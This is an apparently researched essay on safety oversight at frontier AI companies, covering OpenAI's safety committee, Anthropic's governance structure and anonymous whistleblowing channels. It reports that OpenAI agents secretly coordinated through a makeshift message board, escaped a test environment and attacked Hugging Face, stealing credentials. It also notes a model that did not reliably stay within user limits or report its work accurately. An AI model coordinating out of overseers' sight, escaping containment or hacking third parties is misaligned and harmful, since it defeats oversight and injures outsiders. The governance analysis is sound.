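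An AI company could easily repeat BP's mistake with injury rates. It can count how often its chatbot refuses harmful requests, because it receives huge numbers of them, and the refusal rate may improve with every model. But that rate is weak evidence of whether an autonomous agent would break out of a test environment, just as a falling injury rate is weak evidence of whether a blowout is likely. A committee should ask for measures of how well the safeguards against the worst accidents work, such as the share of deliberately planted misbehaviour that the company's monitors catch, or the number of safety tests that staff skipped before a launch.

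The cybersecurity findings apply most directly to AI, because software in both fields can misbehave unnoticed. If an AI developer reports more incidents after forming a safety committee, outsiders should ask how long the incidents went unnoticed and whether the company discovered them itself before concluding that the committee has failed.

Researchers will not be able to repeat the bank studies with frontier developers, because there are far too few developers to detect a moderate effect on rare accidents statistically. They will instead have to follow individual warnings from the first sign of danger to the company's decision.

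## Safety committees at AI companies

OpenAI has had a Safety and Security Committee since May 2024. The committee has strong formal powers and can stop a release, but much less is public about how it used those powers in 2026, when OpenAI's models caused several incidents of the kind such a committee is supposed to prevent.

### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

OpenAI announced the committee in late May 2024, less than ten days after dissolving its Superalignment team, which had studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left, and Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". The new committee's members were the chief executive, Sam Altman; the board's chair, Bret Taylor; and the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Morris (2024) noted in *OpenAI announces new safety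 board after angering employees* that Altman's inclusion was likely to attract scrutiny. The committee could only make recommendations, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

Kolter joined in August. By then the committee also included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command, and some of the company's own technical experts, according to OpenAI (2024). Altman, the chief executive whom the committee was advising, was still a member.

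That changed in September 2024, when the 90-day review ended. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes a smaller committee with no executives, made up of Kolter (the chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. OpenAI gave the committee authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It also promised the members regular contact with its safety and security teams. The committee had already reviewed the test results for o1, a model OpenAI launched that month. The wording did not make clear whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

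A year later OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the plan and set conditions for their consent, several of which concerned the committee.

### The October 2025 agreement

OpenAI signed a six-page agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October 2025. The agreement leaves out some important matters.

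| Subject | What the agreement provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power over releases | The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Whether the committee can also halt training or internal use |
| Approval | A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security | The terms of the contract |
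| The chair | Sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, may attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and receives what its directors receive | Where the other members sit |
| What directors may consider | Only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' money, when the issue is safety or security | Which issues count as safety or security |
| Support | The company must supply staff and technology that the foundation reasonably requests, free of charge | How many staff, if any, work for the committee |
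| Duration | No end date; the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing | How far the foundation may change the committee's authority after giving notice |

Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Their main effect was to make those powers more permanent. Before October 2025, OpenAI's board could have weakened the committee with a vote. Now OpenAI can't withdraw from the agreement by itself, and disputes over it go to a court in San Francisco. The foundation must also tell the attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority, and Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*). This notice gives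 officials time to object, though it is weaker than a requirement for their consent.

The missing contract is a bigger problem because outsiders cannot tell whether it creates a true right of approval or only a veto, so they do not know what would happen if the committee split evenly. The agreement also defines the committee's authority partly by reference to a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which critics have asked OpenAI to release.

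The membership rule bars only the chair from the company's board, though many summaries suggest it is broader. When the agreement took effect, the other three members sat on both boards. The rule about considering only the mission is meant to remove the conflict of interest, because a director who considers the share price while reviewing a dangerous model is breaking the company's charter. But nobody can check what a director was thinking. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law at UCLA, who thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but said of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

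Those directors must also take annual training on their duties to each board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers teach it, so here too the company helps train the directors who oversee it.

The agreement required OpenAI to have, within one year, a second director besides the chair who serves only on the foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that OpenAI features on its website as a customer. The second foundation-only director joined in September, about seven weeks before the deadline.

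### Paul Christiano's appointment

The new director was Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he joined both its board and the committee, and he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He remains a senior adviser there but has stepped back from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

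Christiano's stated views are a better reason to welcome him to OpenAI's board than his expertise, since expertise alone did not make bank directors cautious. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, while stressing that these were subjective estimates. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level, which is an unusual criticism for a new director to have made of the company appointing him.

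He has only one vote on a committee that had four members before he joined. He said that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge every AI developer by behaviour and results they can verify from outside. The committee is hard to judge by that standard.

### Who decides whether OpenAI releases a model

The committee does not make the first decision about a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, gives that decision to management. Combined with the committee's powers, the process works roughly like this:

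1. OpenAI's staff test a model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a body inside the company, judges whether the model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation.
3. Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
4. The company's leaders brief the committee on the tests of major models. The committee can ask for more evidence, demand further safeguards or halt the release.

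In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that OpenAI's safety committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and accepts it as evidence that the committee has used its power.

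Kolter testified under oath, but he chairs the committee and gave no details of when or why the delays happened. Each could have been a two-day wait for paperwork or a two-month effort to fix a dangerous flaw. The public learned of the two delays only because Musk sued. Six months before he testified, Kolter had declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

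OpenAI has not updated the framework since April 2025, although it promises to review it at least once a year. The framework therefore predates the restructuring and does not mention the committee's power to halt a release that the thresholds would allow. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with European rules and with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version because it mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, while the older framework also covers models used only inside the company. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it violates the newer, narrower document.

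According to OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, the most recent official account of the process, a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company's determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. If "may" means that managers choose which decisions the committee sees, they can withhold difficult ones. OpenAI could clarify this by listing the decisions that must go to the committee.

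### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested the committee because OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs beforehand. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence of events from OpenAI's disclosures, independent investigations and press reports.

On 12 May, AI agents that OpenAI was supposed to keep apart began communicating through an improvised message board. One team noticed this that month but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking ability, and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents then found another way onto the internet and spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face, where they stole credentials and copied private code. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took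 part. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police and the public.

People inside OpenAI noticed the danger more than once, but nobody outside the company knows whether the warning reached the directors. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee played any part before the attack, or even whether anyone had told it about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the investigation. That is a proper job for the committee, but an honest investigation would also have to examine what the committee knew in June.

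The committee's best-known power, the right to halt releases, could not have prevented the attack, because the attack happened during a test. The committee's general remit covers model development, but whether it could have ordered OpenAI to stop the test depends on the unpublished contract. Even if it could, members who did not know about the message board would have had no reason to use that power, a weakness Boeing's safety committee shared.

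### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI made several costly safety decisions after the attack. The table separates what the company announced from what is public about the committee.

| Decision in 2026 | Who announced or explained it | The committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| Resume hacking tests, 7 July | OpenAI, in later disclosures | Unknown |
| Investigate the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Oversees the investigation, according to OpenAI |
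| Pause some model development for two weeks in the summer | OpenAI | OpenAI describes the pauses as its own decisions |
| Restart the largest training run, 28 August | OpenAI | Unknown |
| Halt training of some advanced models, late September | OpenAI | OpenAI describes the pauses as its own decisions |
| Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems | OpenAI describes this as its own decision |

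Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported the summer pause, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported the second. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within limits set by users or accurately telling them what work it had done. But the model was also less likely than earlier ones to give up on a hard task.

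A safety committee exists to stop releases like this one, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI's committee stopped it. OpenAI's statements are consistent with three possibilities. Managers may have made the decision and told the committee afterwards. They may have consulted the committee first and found that it agreed. Or the committee may have insisted, and OpenAI may have preferred to present the decision as its own choice. The first would reflect well on OpenAI's managers but would not show whether the committee is effective.

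The missing update to the Preparedness Framework is easier to judge, because doing so requires no secret information. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached its highest risk level, "Critical", and to set out the safeguards such a model would need. On 1 September 2026 it gave Astra that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems when given the right tools and access. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not yet updated the framework and so had to improvise the safeguards. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime.

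The steps happened in the wrong order, which a committee could have prevented by reading one public document and asking when the new version would be ready. In 2024 OpenAI had promised that the committee would approve its safety framework for launches. Either the committee did not press for the update, or it did and OpenAI went ahead without it, and neither possibility is reassuring.

### Whether the committee can do its job

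Critics and defenders mostly agree about the committee's formal powers but disagree about whether part-time directors can use them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, was "cautiously optimistic" in November 2025, particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later he helped write the Not For Private Gain review, which found no public evidence that the foundation had staff overseeing the company. The foundation had hired people to run its grants but had no chief executive.

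Taylor, who chairs both boards, added to the critics' concerns when he testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grant-making organisation. He had been asked about safety research, so he may have just answered a narrow question clumsily. But if the foundation's chair thinks of safety as the company's job, the foundation is less likely to spend money checking it.

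Under the 2025 agreement, the foundation can request staff, models and technical support from the company, and if the two sides disagree about what it reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides. Five or six engineers who reported to Kolter and had access to the same logs as OpenAI's security team would have had some chance of learning about the message board in May. If the committee still has no staff of its own, its members should explain why they have not used the right to request them.

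### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic relies less on a committee than on control over who becomes a director. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds special Class T shares that let it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money.

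The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The board then had seven directors: Narasimhan, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell.

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026, and its prospectus set out how it would be controlled after listing. The trust elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, through a single share owned by a company called Founder LLC. Ordinary investors hold the remaining 49.9 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, and the majority decides, so four founders can outvote all other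 shareholders.

The trust can dismiss Dario Amodei only through the board, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The trust's four directors hold a majority of one, so they could remove him if they all agreed, but they would have to stay united under great pressure. If one of them hesitated, the other three would need a vote from Razavi, Daniela Amodei or Dario Amodei himself.

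Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is a company executive or an AI researcher, but Narasimhan's industry has long experience of holding back products until evidence shows they are safe. Two members is very few, because either can deadlock the committee, and if one is ill, the other must oversee safety and risk alone.

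According to a Reuters report on the filing, carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust was designed to make Anthropic's board more independent but also exempts the company from one of Nasdaq's usual rules on independence. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Such companies don't need an independent nominating committee, which normally proposes candidates for the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

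The prospectus is much less clear about who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that the board make such decisions. Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom* reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, gives final approval of risk reviews to the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy. The board and the trust receive the approved reports and the reviewers' comments, so if this account is right, Anthropic's directors learn of the decision after it has been made. The account is second-hand and from a minor outlet, and approving a risk review is not quite the same as approving a launch.

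### How the two arrangements compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Safety and Security Committee, on the foundation's board | Safety and risk committee, on the company's board |
| Members announced | Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and, since September 2026, Christiano | Narasimhan and Liddell |
| Who first decides on a release | The chief executive or someone he designates | Unclear from the prospectus; apparently management |
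| Can the committee stop a release? | Yes | The prospectus does not make it clear |
| What directors must weigh on safety | The mission only | Shareholders' money, the people affected, and the company's public purpose |
| Who chooses the company's directors | The foundation's board | The trust chooses four, and the founders control the vote on three |
| Outside check on changes | Agreements with two attorneys general | Several groups inside the structure must agree |

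OpenAI's committee has clearer power over a particular model, and an outside official watches for attempts to weaken it. Anthropic does much better than OpenAI at separating the people who choose most directors from the people they supervise, because most of the OpenAI foundation's directors also sit on the board they appoint. OpenAI's design should work better for a single dangerous launch, while Anthropic's would be more useful if the problem were the chief executive.

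The third-from-last row of the table could matter most in a close case. An Anthropic director can legally give some weight to the revenue a delay would cost, but an OpenAI director cannot, at least if the issue counts as a safety or security issue.

Defenders of Anthropic's design argue that it protects the company from investors who want faster growth. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that the company called its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in the filing. The company also warned investors that the structure could lead to decisions that reduce the value of their shares. Frazier called the arrangement one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen, but also a gamble on the trustees' character. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which may have preserved the mission or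 just produced trustees who think like the founders.

Sceptics doubt that the trust would prevail in a serious dispute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong that predates the prospectus, warned that the trust's governing documents could leave it without practical power even if nobody had intended this. The prospectus partly answers that worry, since the trust now elects a majority of the board. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees side with them. A clause that gives staff the deciding vote deserves attention, because OpenAI's employees helped to bring Altman back in 2023. Thezvi also considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Frazier's concern that the trustees may be too close to the founders to challenge them and thezvi's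 concern that they may be too weak to succeed both seem justified.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

The other four companies that signed the White House accord also promised to designate an independent board committee. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

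A company can keep this promise by designating an existing committee. If its audit committee is already independent, for example, the board can add AI to that committee's charter. The companies were aiming for a first meeting by the end of January 2027, so a company that had not named its committee in December 2026 could still have been on schedule. Anthropic's safety and risk committee seems an obvious candidate because neither member works for the company. OpenAI could designate its Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation's board. The 2025 agreement also requires the company's own board to have an audit and risk committee made up entirely of independent directors, and OpenAI could designate that one instead. If it did, outside evaluators could end up reporting to a committee with no stated power to stop a release.

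Outsiders will need the charters of the other four companies' committees to learn what those committees can do. Shareholders in a listed company can usually find the charter on its website and the members' names in its annual proxy statement, which the company sends out before they vote.

A committee's formal independence will matter less where one person dominates the company, as Zuckerberg does at Meta. Musk runs both SpaceX and xAI, and SpaceX's stock-market listing concentrated power in his hands. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, have to persuade one another.

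## How an anonymous reporting channel works

An anonymous reporting channel lets employees raise concerns without giving their names, and California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have one. A safety committee can act only on dangers it hears about. Employees could use the channel to report something like the agents' message board at OpenAI. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone told its directors about the message board before the attack on Hugging Face.

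An anonymous reporting channel starts with a form or telephone number. ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), an international standard, sets out four steps for handling a report: receiving it, assessing it, addressing the wrongdoing and concluding the case. In practice, more people handle a report than these steps suggest, and it can get lost with any of them.

### One report, from submission to the boardroom

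In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer with 3,000 employees plans to release a model in five weeks. Six people tested whether the model could break into computer networks. After the model solved four of the twelve hardest tasks, their manager dropped all twelve from the results, and the slide for directors now lists the model as having passed. One of the six decides to report this.

1. She fills in a web form on her own phone and receives a case number and a password. Only the outside company that runs the form sees what she wrote. She may give up at this point if the form asks for a name or opens only on a work laptop, where the security team could log her visit.
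2. The provider removes identifying data, such as her internet address, the author's name stored in an attached file, and phrases like "as I told Mark on Tuesday". Its staff see both versions, while the developer sees only the cleaned one. If they cut too much, they may delete the detail that would let someone check the claim.
3. The developer's compliance staff put questions to her through a two-way mailbox, which she opens with her password. They see her answers but not her name. If she never logs in again, they may close the case for lack of information.
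4. A compliance officer sorts the report by subject and urgency. Most reports he reads are about how colleagues treat each other, so he may file this one under "other" or ask the testing manager what it means.
5. An investigator reads the report, the test records and any interviews. The people she interviews learn that someone is asking questions. An investigator who can't read test records may accept the manager's explanation that the twelve tasks were faulty.
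6. An executive reads the investigator's findings and decides what to do. He may treat the case as a disciplinary matter, reprimand the manager and leave the launch date alone, so that nobody reruns the tasks.
7. The reporter reads the outcome in her mailbox. This is her last chance to point out that the investigator examined the wrong test, but she can't do so if the message says only "case closed".
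8. The directors receive a quarterly summary. If it gives only totals, her warning is one of fourteen closed cases in the row marked "other".

The third step often fails. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells reporting systems, so its data describe its own customers. At the median organisation, only 31 per cent of anonymous reporters returned to the system after filing, the highest share in five years. The provider can make a return more likely by telling the reporter, before she closes the page, which day to check back for questions.

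Slow investigations are a further problem for an AI company. The median case in NAVEX's data took 28 days to close, which would leave the developer one week before its launch. A board can address both this delay and the uninformative summary by requiring that any report alleging a hazard in an unreleased model, or misleading information in board papers, be sent in full to the chair of the safety committee within a day, without waiting for the investigation.

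### Anonymous and confidential reports

A report is anonymous if nobody who handles it knows the reporter's name, and confidential if a few people know the name and have promised not to disclose it. Companies often use the two words interchangeably.

Confidential reports are easier to investigate than anonymous ones. The investigator can meet the reporter, judge how much she knows and ask her to explain a chart. The company can also check a year later whether she has lost her job or missed a promotion, which it can't do for someone it can't identify. However, her safety depends on a few people refusing to answer if a senior manager asks who she is.

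Anonymity removes that dependence, at least for the employee's name, but a company's policy may still contain exceptions. In 2016, for example, the British bank Barclays had a policy that protected anonymous employees unless its investigators found that their allegations were false and malicious, in which case the bank could try to identify and discipline them. An honest employee with incomplete evidence might reasonably worry about who would make that judgement.

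### Four kinds of channel

| Channel | Who hears the report first | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone hotline | An operator, often at an outside company | The operator can ask questions at once | The operator may garble a technical warning |
| Outsourced ombudsperson | An outside lawyer or other neutral person, who may know the name | Can vouch for the reporter without naming her | The company pays the fees and can end the contract |
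| Web mailbox | The provider, or whoever in the company holds the login | The reporter can attach records and answer questions later | Many reporters never come back |
| Direct line to the board | A named director | Avoids management | Directors have little time and may pass the report to management |

Employees increasingly prefer to report online. Safecall (2026), another provider, says that 71 per cent of the reports it handles now arrive through the web. According to NAVEX, 71 per cent of web reports at the median organisation are anonymous, compared with 50 per cent of hotline reports, though this may be because people who want to stay anonymous choose the web.

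For a frontier developer, a web mailbox run by an outside company is the best basic design, because a warning about a model usually needs attachments and several rounds of questions. An ombudsperson who understands machine learning would be a valuable addition, because she could discuss an engineer's half-formed worry before the engineer writes anything down, and could tell the board that the source is in a position to know.

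### When the accused controls the channel

None of these designs protects a reporter if her report reaches the person she is accusing. In June 2016 a Barclays director received an anonymous letter signed "John Q. Public". It raised concerns about an employee, the bank's decision to hire him, and how the chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with those concerns at a previous employer. The *Final Notice* (2018) from the FCA, the British regulator that later fined Staley, describes what happened next.

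The letter had gone straight to the board, but the bank forwarded it to its compliance department the same day, and Staley had a copy within two days. On 28 June he asked the bank's security staff to find the author. The next day colleagues advised him against it, and he stopped. In July he wrongly concluded from a telephone call that compliance no longer regarded the letter as a whistleblowing case, and he told security to resume. Through contacts in the United States, security staff learned the date, time and place the postage was bought and how much it cost, and they tried to get video of the buyer. They never identified the author. The board found out about the search in early 2017, several months after it ended.

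The whistleblowing team belonged to the compliance department and reported serious cases to senior management. So on 5 July, Staley received its monthly summary of significant cases, which included the letter about him and a second on the same subject.

The bank's investigators found the allegations unsubstantiated, but the search still gave every Barclays employee a reason to doubt the promise of anonymity. Staley paid two regulators £642,430 in fines, the Law Gazette reported. The regulators did not fine Barclays, but until the end of 2020 it had to send them a yearly report on whistleblowing cases against its senior managers and on any attempt to identify an anonymous reporter, according to the Bank of England. A safety committee at an AI company could demand the same report from management without waiting for a regulator to require it.

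An executive who controls a reporting channel can undermine a report without trying to find out who sent it. He can reclassify a safety warning as a personnel complaint, choose a friendly investigator, or leave the case out of the summary for directors. Boards should therefore decide who will receive reports before any arrive. The provider's software can send every report that names a senior executive or the head of compliance to the committee chair alone. Security staff should need the chair's written consent before they try to trace anyone. This rule is particularly important at an AI company, where security staff can probably see who opened which file and when.

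### How the content identifies the reporter

The facts in an anonymous report can reveal who wrote it. If any of 3,000 employees could have sent the report about the twelve missing tasks, a manager guessing at random would have a 1-in-3,000 chance of being right. But only six people knew about the tasks, so his chance is 1 in 6. If two of the six were on holiday that week, it is 1 in 4. If one of the remaining four objected when he dropped the tasks, he has a strong reason to suspect that person.

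Anonymous reporters on AI safety teams are especially easy to identify. The teams are small, their members specialise, and the most serious warnings often rest on a result that only a few people have seen. A conscientious engineer will usually have raised the problem openly before reporting it, which makes her the obvious suspect.

She can reduce the risk by telling investigators where to look and leaving out what she saw. Anyone with access to both documents could have written "Compare the task list in the test plan with the list in the results." If 200 people have that access, the manager's chance of guessing who wrote it falls to 1 in 200. But investigators must then find the problem themselves, and they may not realise how serious it is.

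Even an anonymous report can reveal its author through the response it triggers. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, point out that an organisation may never see a report but can see an auditor arrive soon after. If only a few employees knew about the problem, the audit suggests who reported it. They consider this danger acute at AI developers, where employees and contractors are likely to be the first to notice many risks.

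*Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a reporting system should let the organisation justify any later intervention on grounds independent of the report. A developer could do this by having an independent team rerun a sample of safety tests before every major launch. When the report about the missing tasks arrives, the team can add those tasks to its next sample, and the manager sees only a routine check. This suits small teams because investigators can act on a single report without revealing that they received one.

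Investigators also affect whether the reporter's colleagues support her. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models this problem in Britain's National Health Service. If an investigation treats a whole team as suspect from the start, every colleague who gives evidence risks scrutiny of their own conduct. The paper recommends that investigators establish whether the problem concerns one person or the whole system, and tell colleagues the answer, before asking them for evidence. It also recommends asking on terms that keep the evidence separate from questions about the colleagues' own behaviour. The result is theoretical, but it fits the invented case. The other five testers know what the manager did, and they are more likely to confirm it if they do not think they are accused too.

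### Why deliberate noise can help people speak

In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) offer a more radical way to protect reporters. Their model has three parties, who in an AI company might be the directors, a manager who may be misbehaving, and an engineer who knows whether he is. The manager cannot see what the engineer tells the directors, but he can see whether they intervene. If they intervene only after she reports him, he can keep her quiet by threatening to punish her for any intervention. The 2019 version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, concludes that responding too readily to reports shuts down communication.

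The directors therefore have to make their actions depend less on reports. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest first getting people to complain and then increasing enforcement, without changing how much an intervention reveals about whether someone complained. For example, directors might begin by inspecting 1 per cent of teams without a complaint and 3 per cent of teams with one. Later they could raise these figures to 20 and 60 per cent. An inspection is three times as likely after a complaint in both periods, so it gives a manager no more reason to suspect a complaint than before.

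The advice to ignore some complaints is hard to accept for dangerous AI. Ignoring 40 per cent of complaints about petty theft costs a company some money, but directors cannot responsibly ignore a warning that a model can break into networks. They can still follow the advice to inspect more teams that nobody has complained about.

Surveys can use the same idea more safely. In a method called hard garbling, a computer keeps every "yes" answer and changes a random share of the "no" answers to "yes". An employee who complained can then say that the computer changed their answer.

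Suppose a company asks 1,000 employees whether anyone has pressed them to alter a safety test. Fifty (5 per cent) truthfully answer "yes" and the rest answer "no". The computer changes each "no" to "yes" with a probability of 0.2, which adds about 190 false complaints. The company then records about 240 "yes" answers, or 24 per cent. If *r* is the recorded share and *g* is the probability of a change, the true share is (*r* − *g*) / (1 − *g*). Here that is (0.24 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 5 per cent.

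The company learns how common the problem is but not who complained, since only 50 of the 240 recorded complaints are genuine. Each recorded complaint has about a 21 per cent chance of being real, compared with a 5 per cent chance that an employee picked at random has a genuine complaint, so the protection is partial. A recorded "no" also shows for certain that an employee did not complain, because the computer never changes a "yes".

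The noise makes the estimate less precise. Even with 1,000 employees, chance could easily move the result from 5 per cent to anywhere between 2 and 8 per cent. The company can avoid most of this error by fixing in advance how many answers the computer will change, but employees then have less protection if the data leak.

### The experiment in Bangladesh

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2024) tested hard garbling at one of the largest clothing manufacturers in Bangladesh. The company's senior managers suspected they knew only the "tip of the iceberg" about how supervisors treated workers. About 80 per cent of workers were women, and over 90 per cent of managers were men.

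Interviewers from a Bangladeshi research institute telephoned 2,245 workers at two factories that make denim products. They asked whether the workers' supervisors had threatened them, or harassed them physically or sexually, in the past year, and said that senior managers would see the results. The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct questions or to hard garbling with a 20 per cent rate of change. With hard garbling, the interviewer explained that the system would record at least one in five answers as "yes", and then checked that the worker understood.

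The researchers also randomly varied whether interviewers spent extra time building trust and whether they asked questions that would identify the worker's supervisor and production team.

The table shows the answers to direct questions and the estimated effect of hard garbling, after removing the false complaints. The relative increases come from a separate summary of the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues.

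| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling, in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 | 271% |

Random assignment makes it likely that the method caused the rise. The percentage increases look large partly because so few workers reported harassment when asked directly. The estimates are also imprecise: for physical harassment, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 8 percentage points. The experiment measured what workers reported, not what supervisors did, though few workers would probably invent complaints because a computer was adding false ones.

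Building trust had no clear overall effect. Leaving out the questions about supervisors and teams did not clearly help either, and it prevented the researchers from calculating how many managers were responsible. Workers may have felt that omitting these questions gave them little protection, since the interviewer had just called them on their own phones. A company that only deletes the "department" box from its reporting form probably won't get many more reports.

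The answers also showed that victims were isolated. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), an account by the researchers, estimates that 40 per cent of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, and that a second worker reported it in only 8 per cent of those teams. A company that waits for two complaints before investigating would therefore miss most cases.

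Nobody yet knows whether the benefit lasts. Boudreau and colleagues warn that managers may respond to greater anonymity with harsher threats, and that workers may learn to make false complaints against managers who behave well. Either response would make a later rise or fall in complaints hard to interpret.

### What noise cannot do

Most recorded complaints in the example are false, so they justify only mild action against any one person. VoxDev suggests sending a manager on a course or reviewing his work more thoroughly, and says that dismissal would require a separate investigation.

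The method works worst in small groups. In a team of 20 with one genuine complaint, the computer would add about four false ones, but it could easily add anywhere from one to seven. Most AI safety teams are too small for a separate result to be very informative unless the company fixes the number of changes in advance.

More fundamentally, a "yes" answer cannot explain a technical risk. Directors could learn from a survey that 5 per cent of employees had felt pressure to alter a test, but not that a model had solved four hacking tasks that a manager then removed. They need such details to decide whether to delay a launch, and adding noise would make them useless.

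Richter and Kusner find a similar limit when they apply noise to audits. They prove that the simplest approach, in which an auditor sometimes follows the reports and otherwise picks a team at random, is barely better than chance if it protects reporters well. With ten teams and a strict privacy setting that lets one report change the chance of any outcome by at most 5 percentage points, the auditor would choose the most-reported team at most 15 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. They propose adding noise to a running count of reports about each team, which did much better in simulations but works well only when one team has far more reports than the others. Under the same privacy setting, a lone engineer's warning still could not raise the chance of an audit by more than 5 percentage points.

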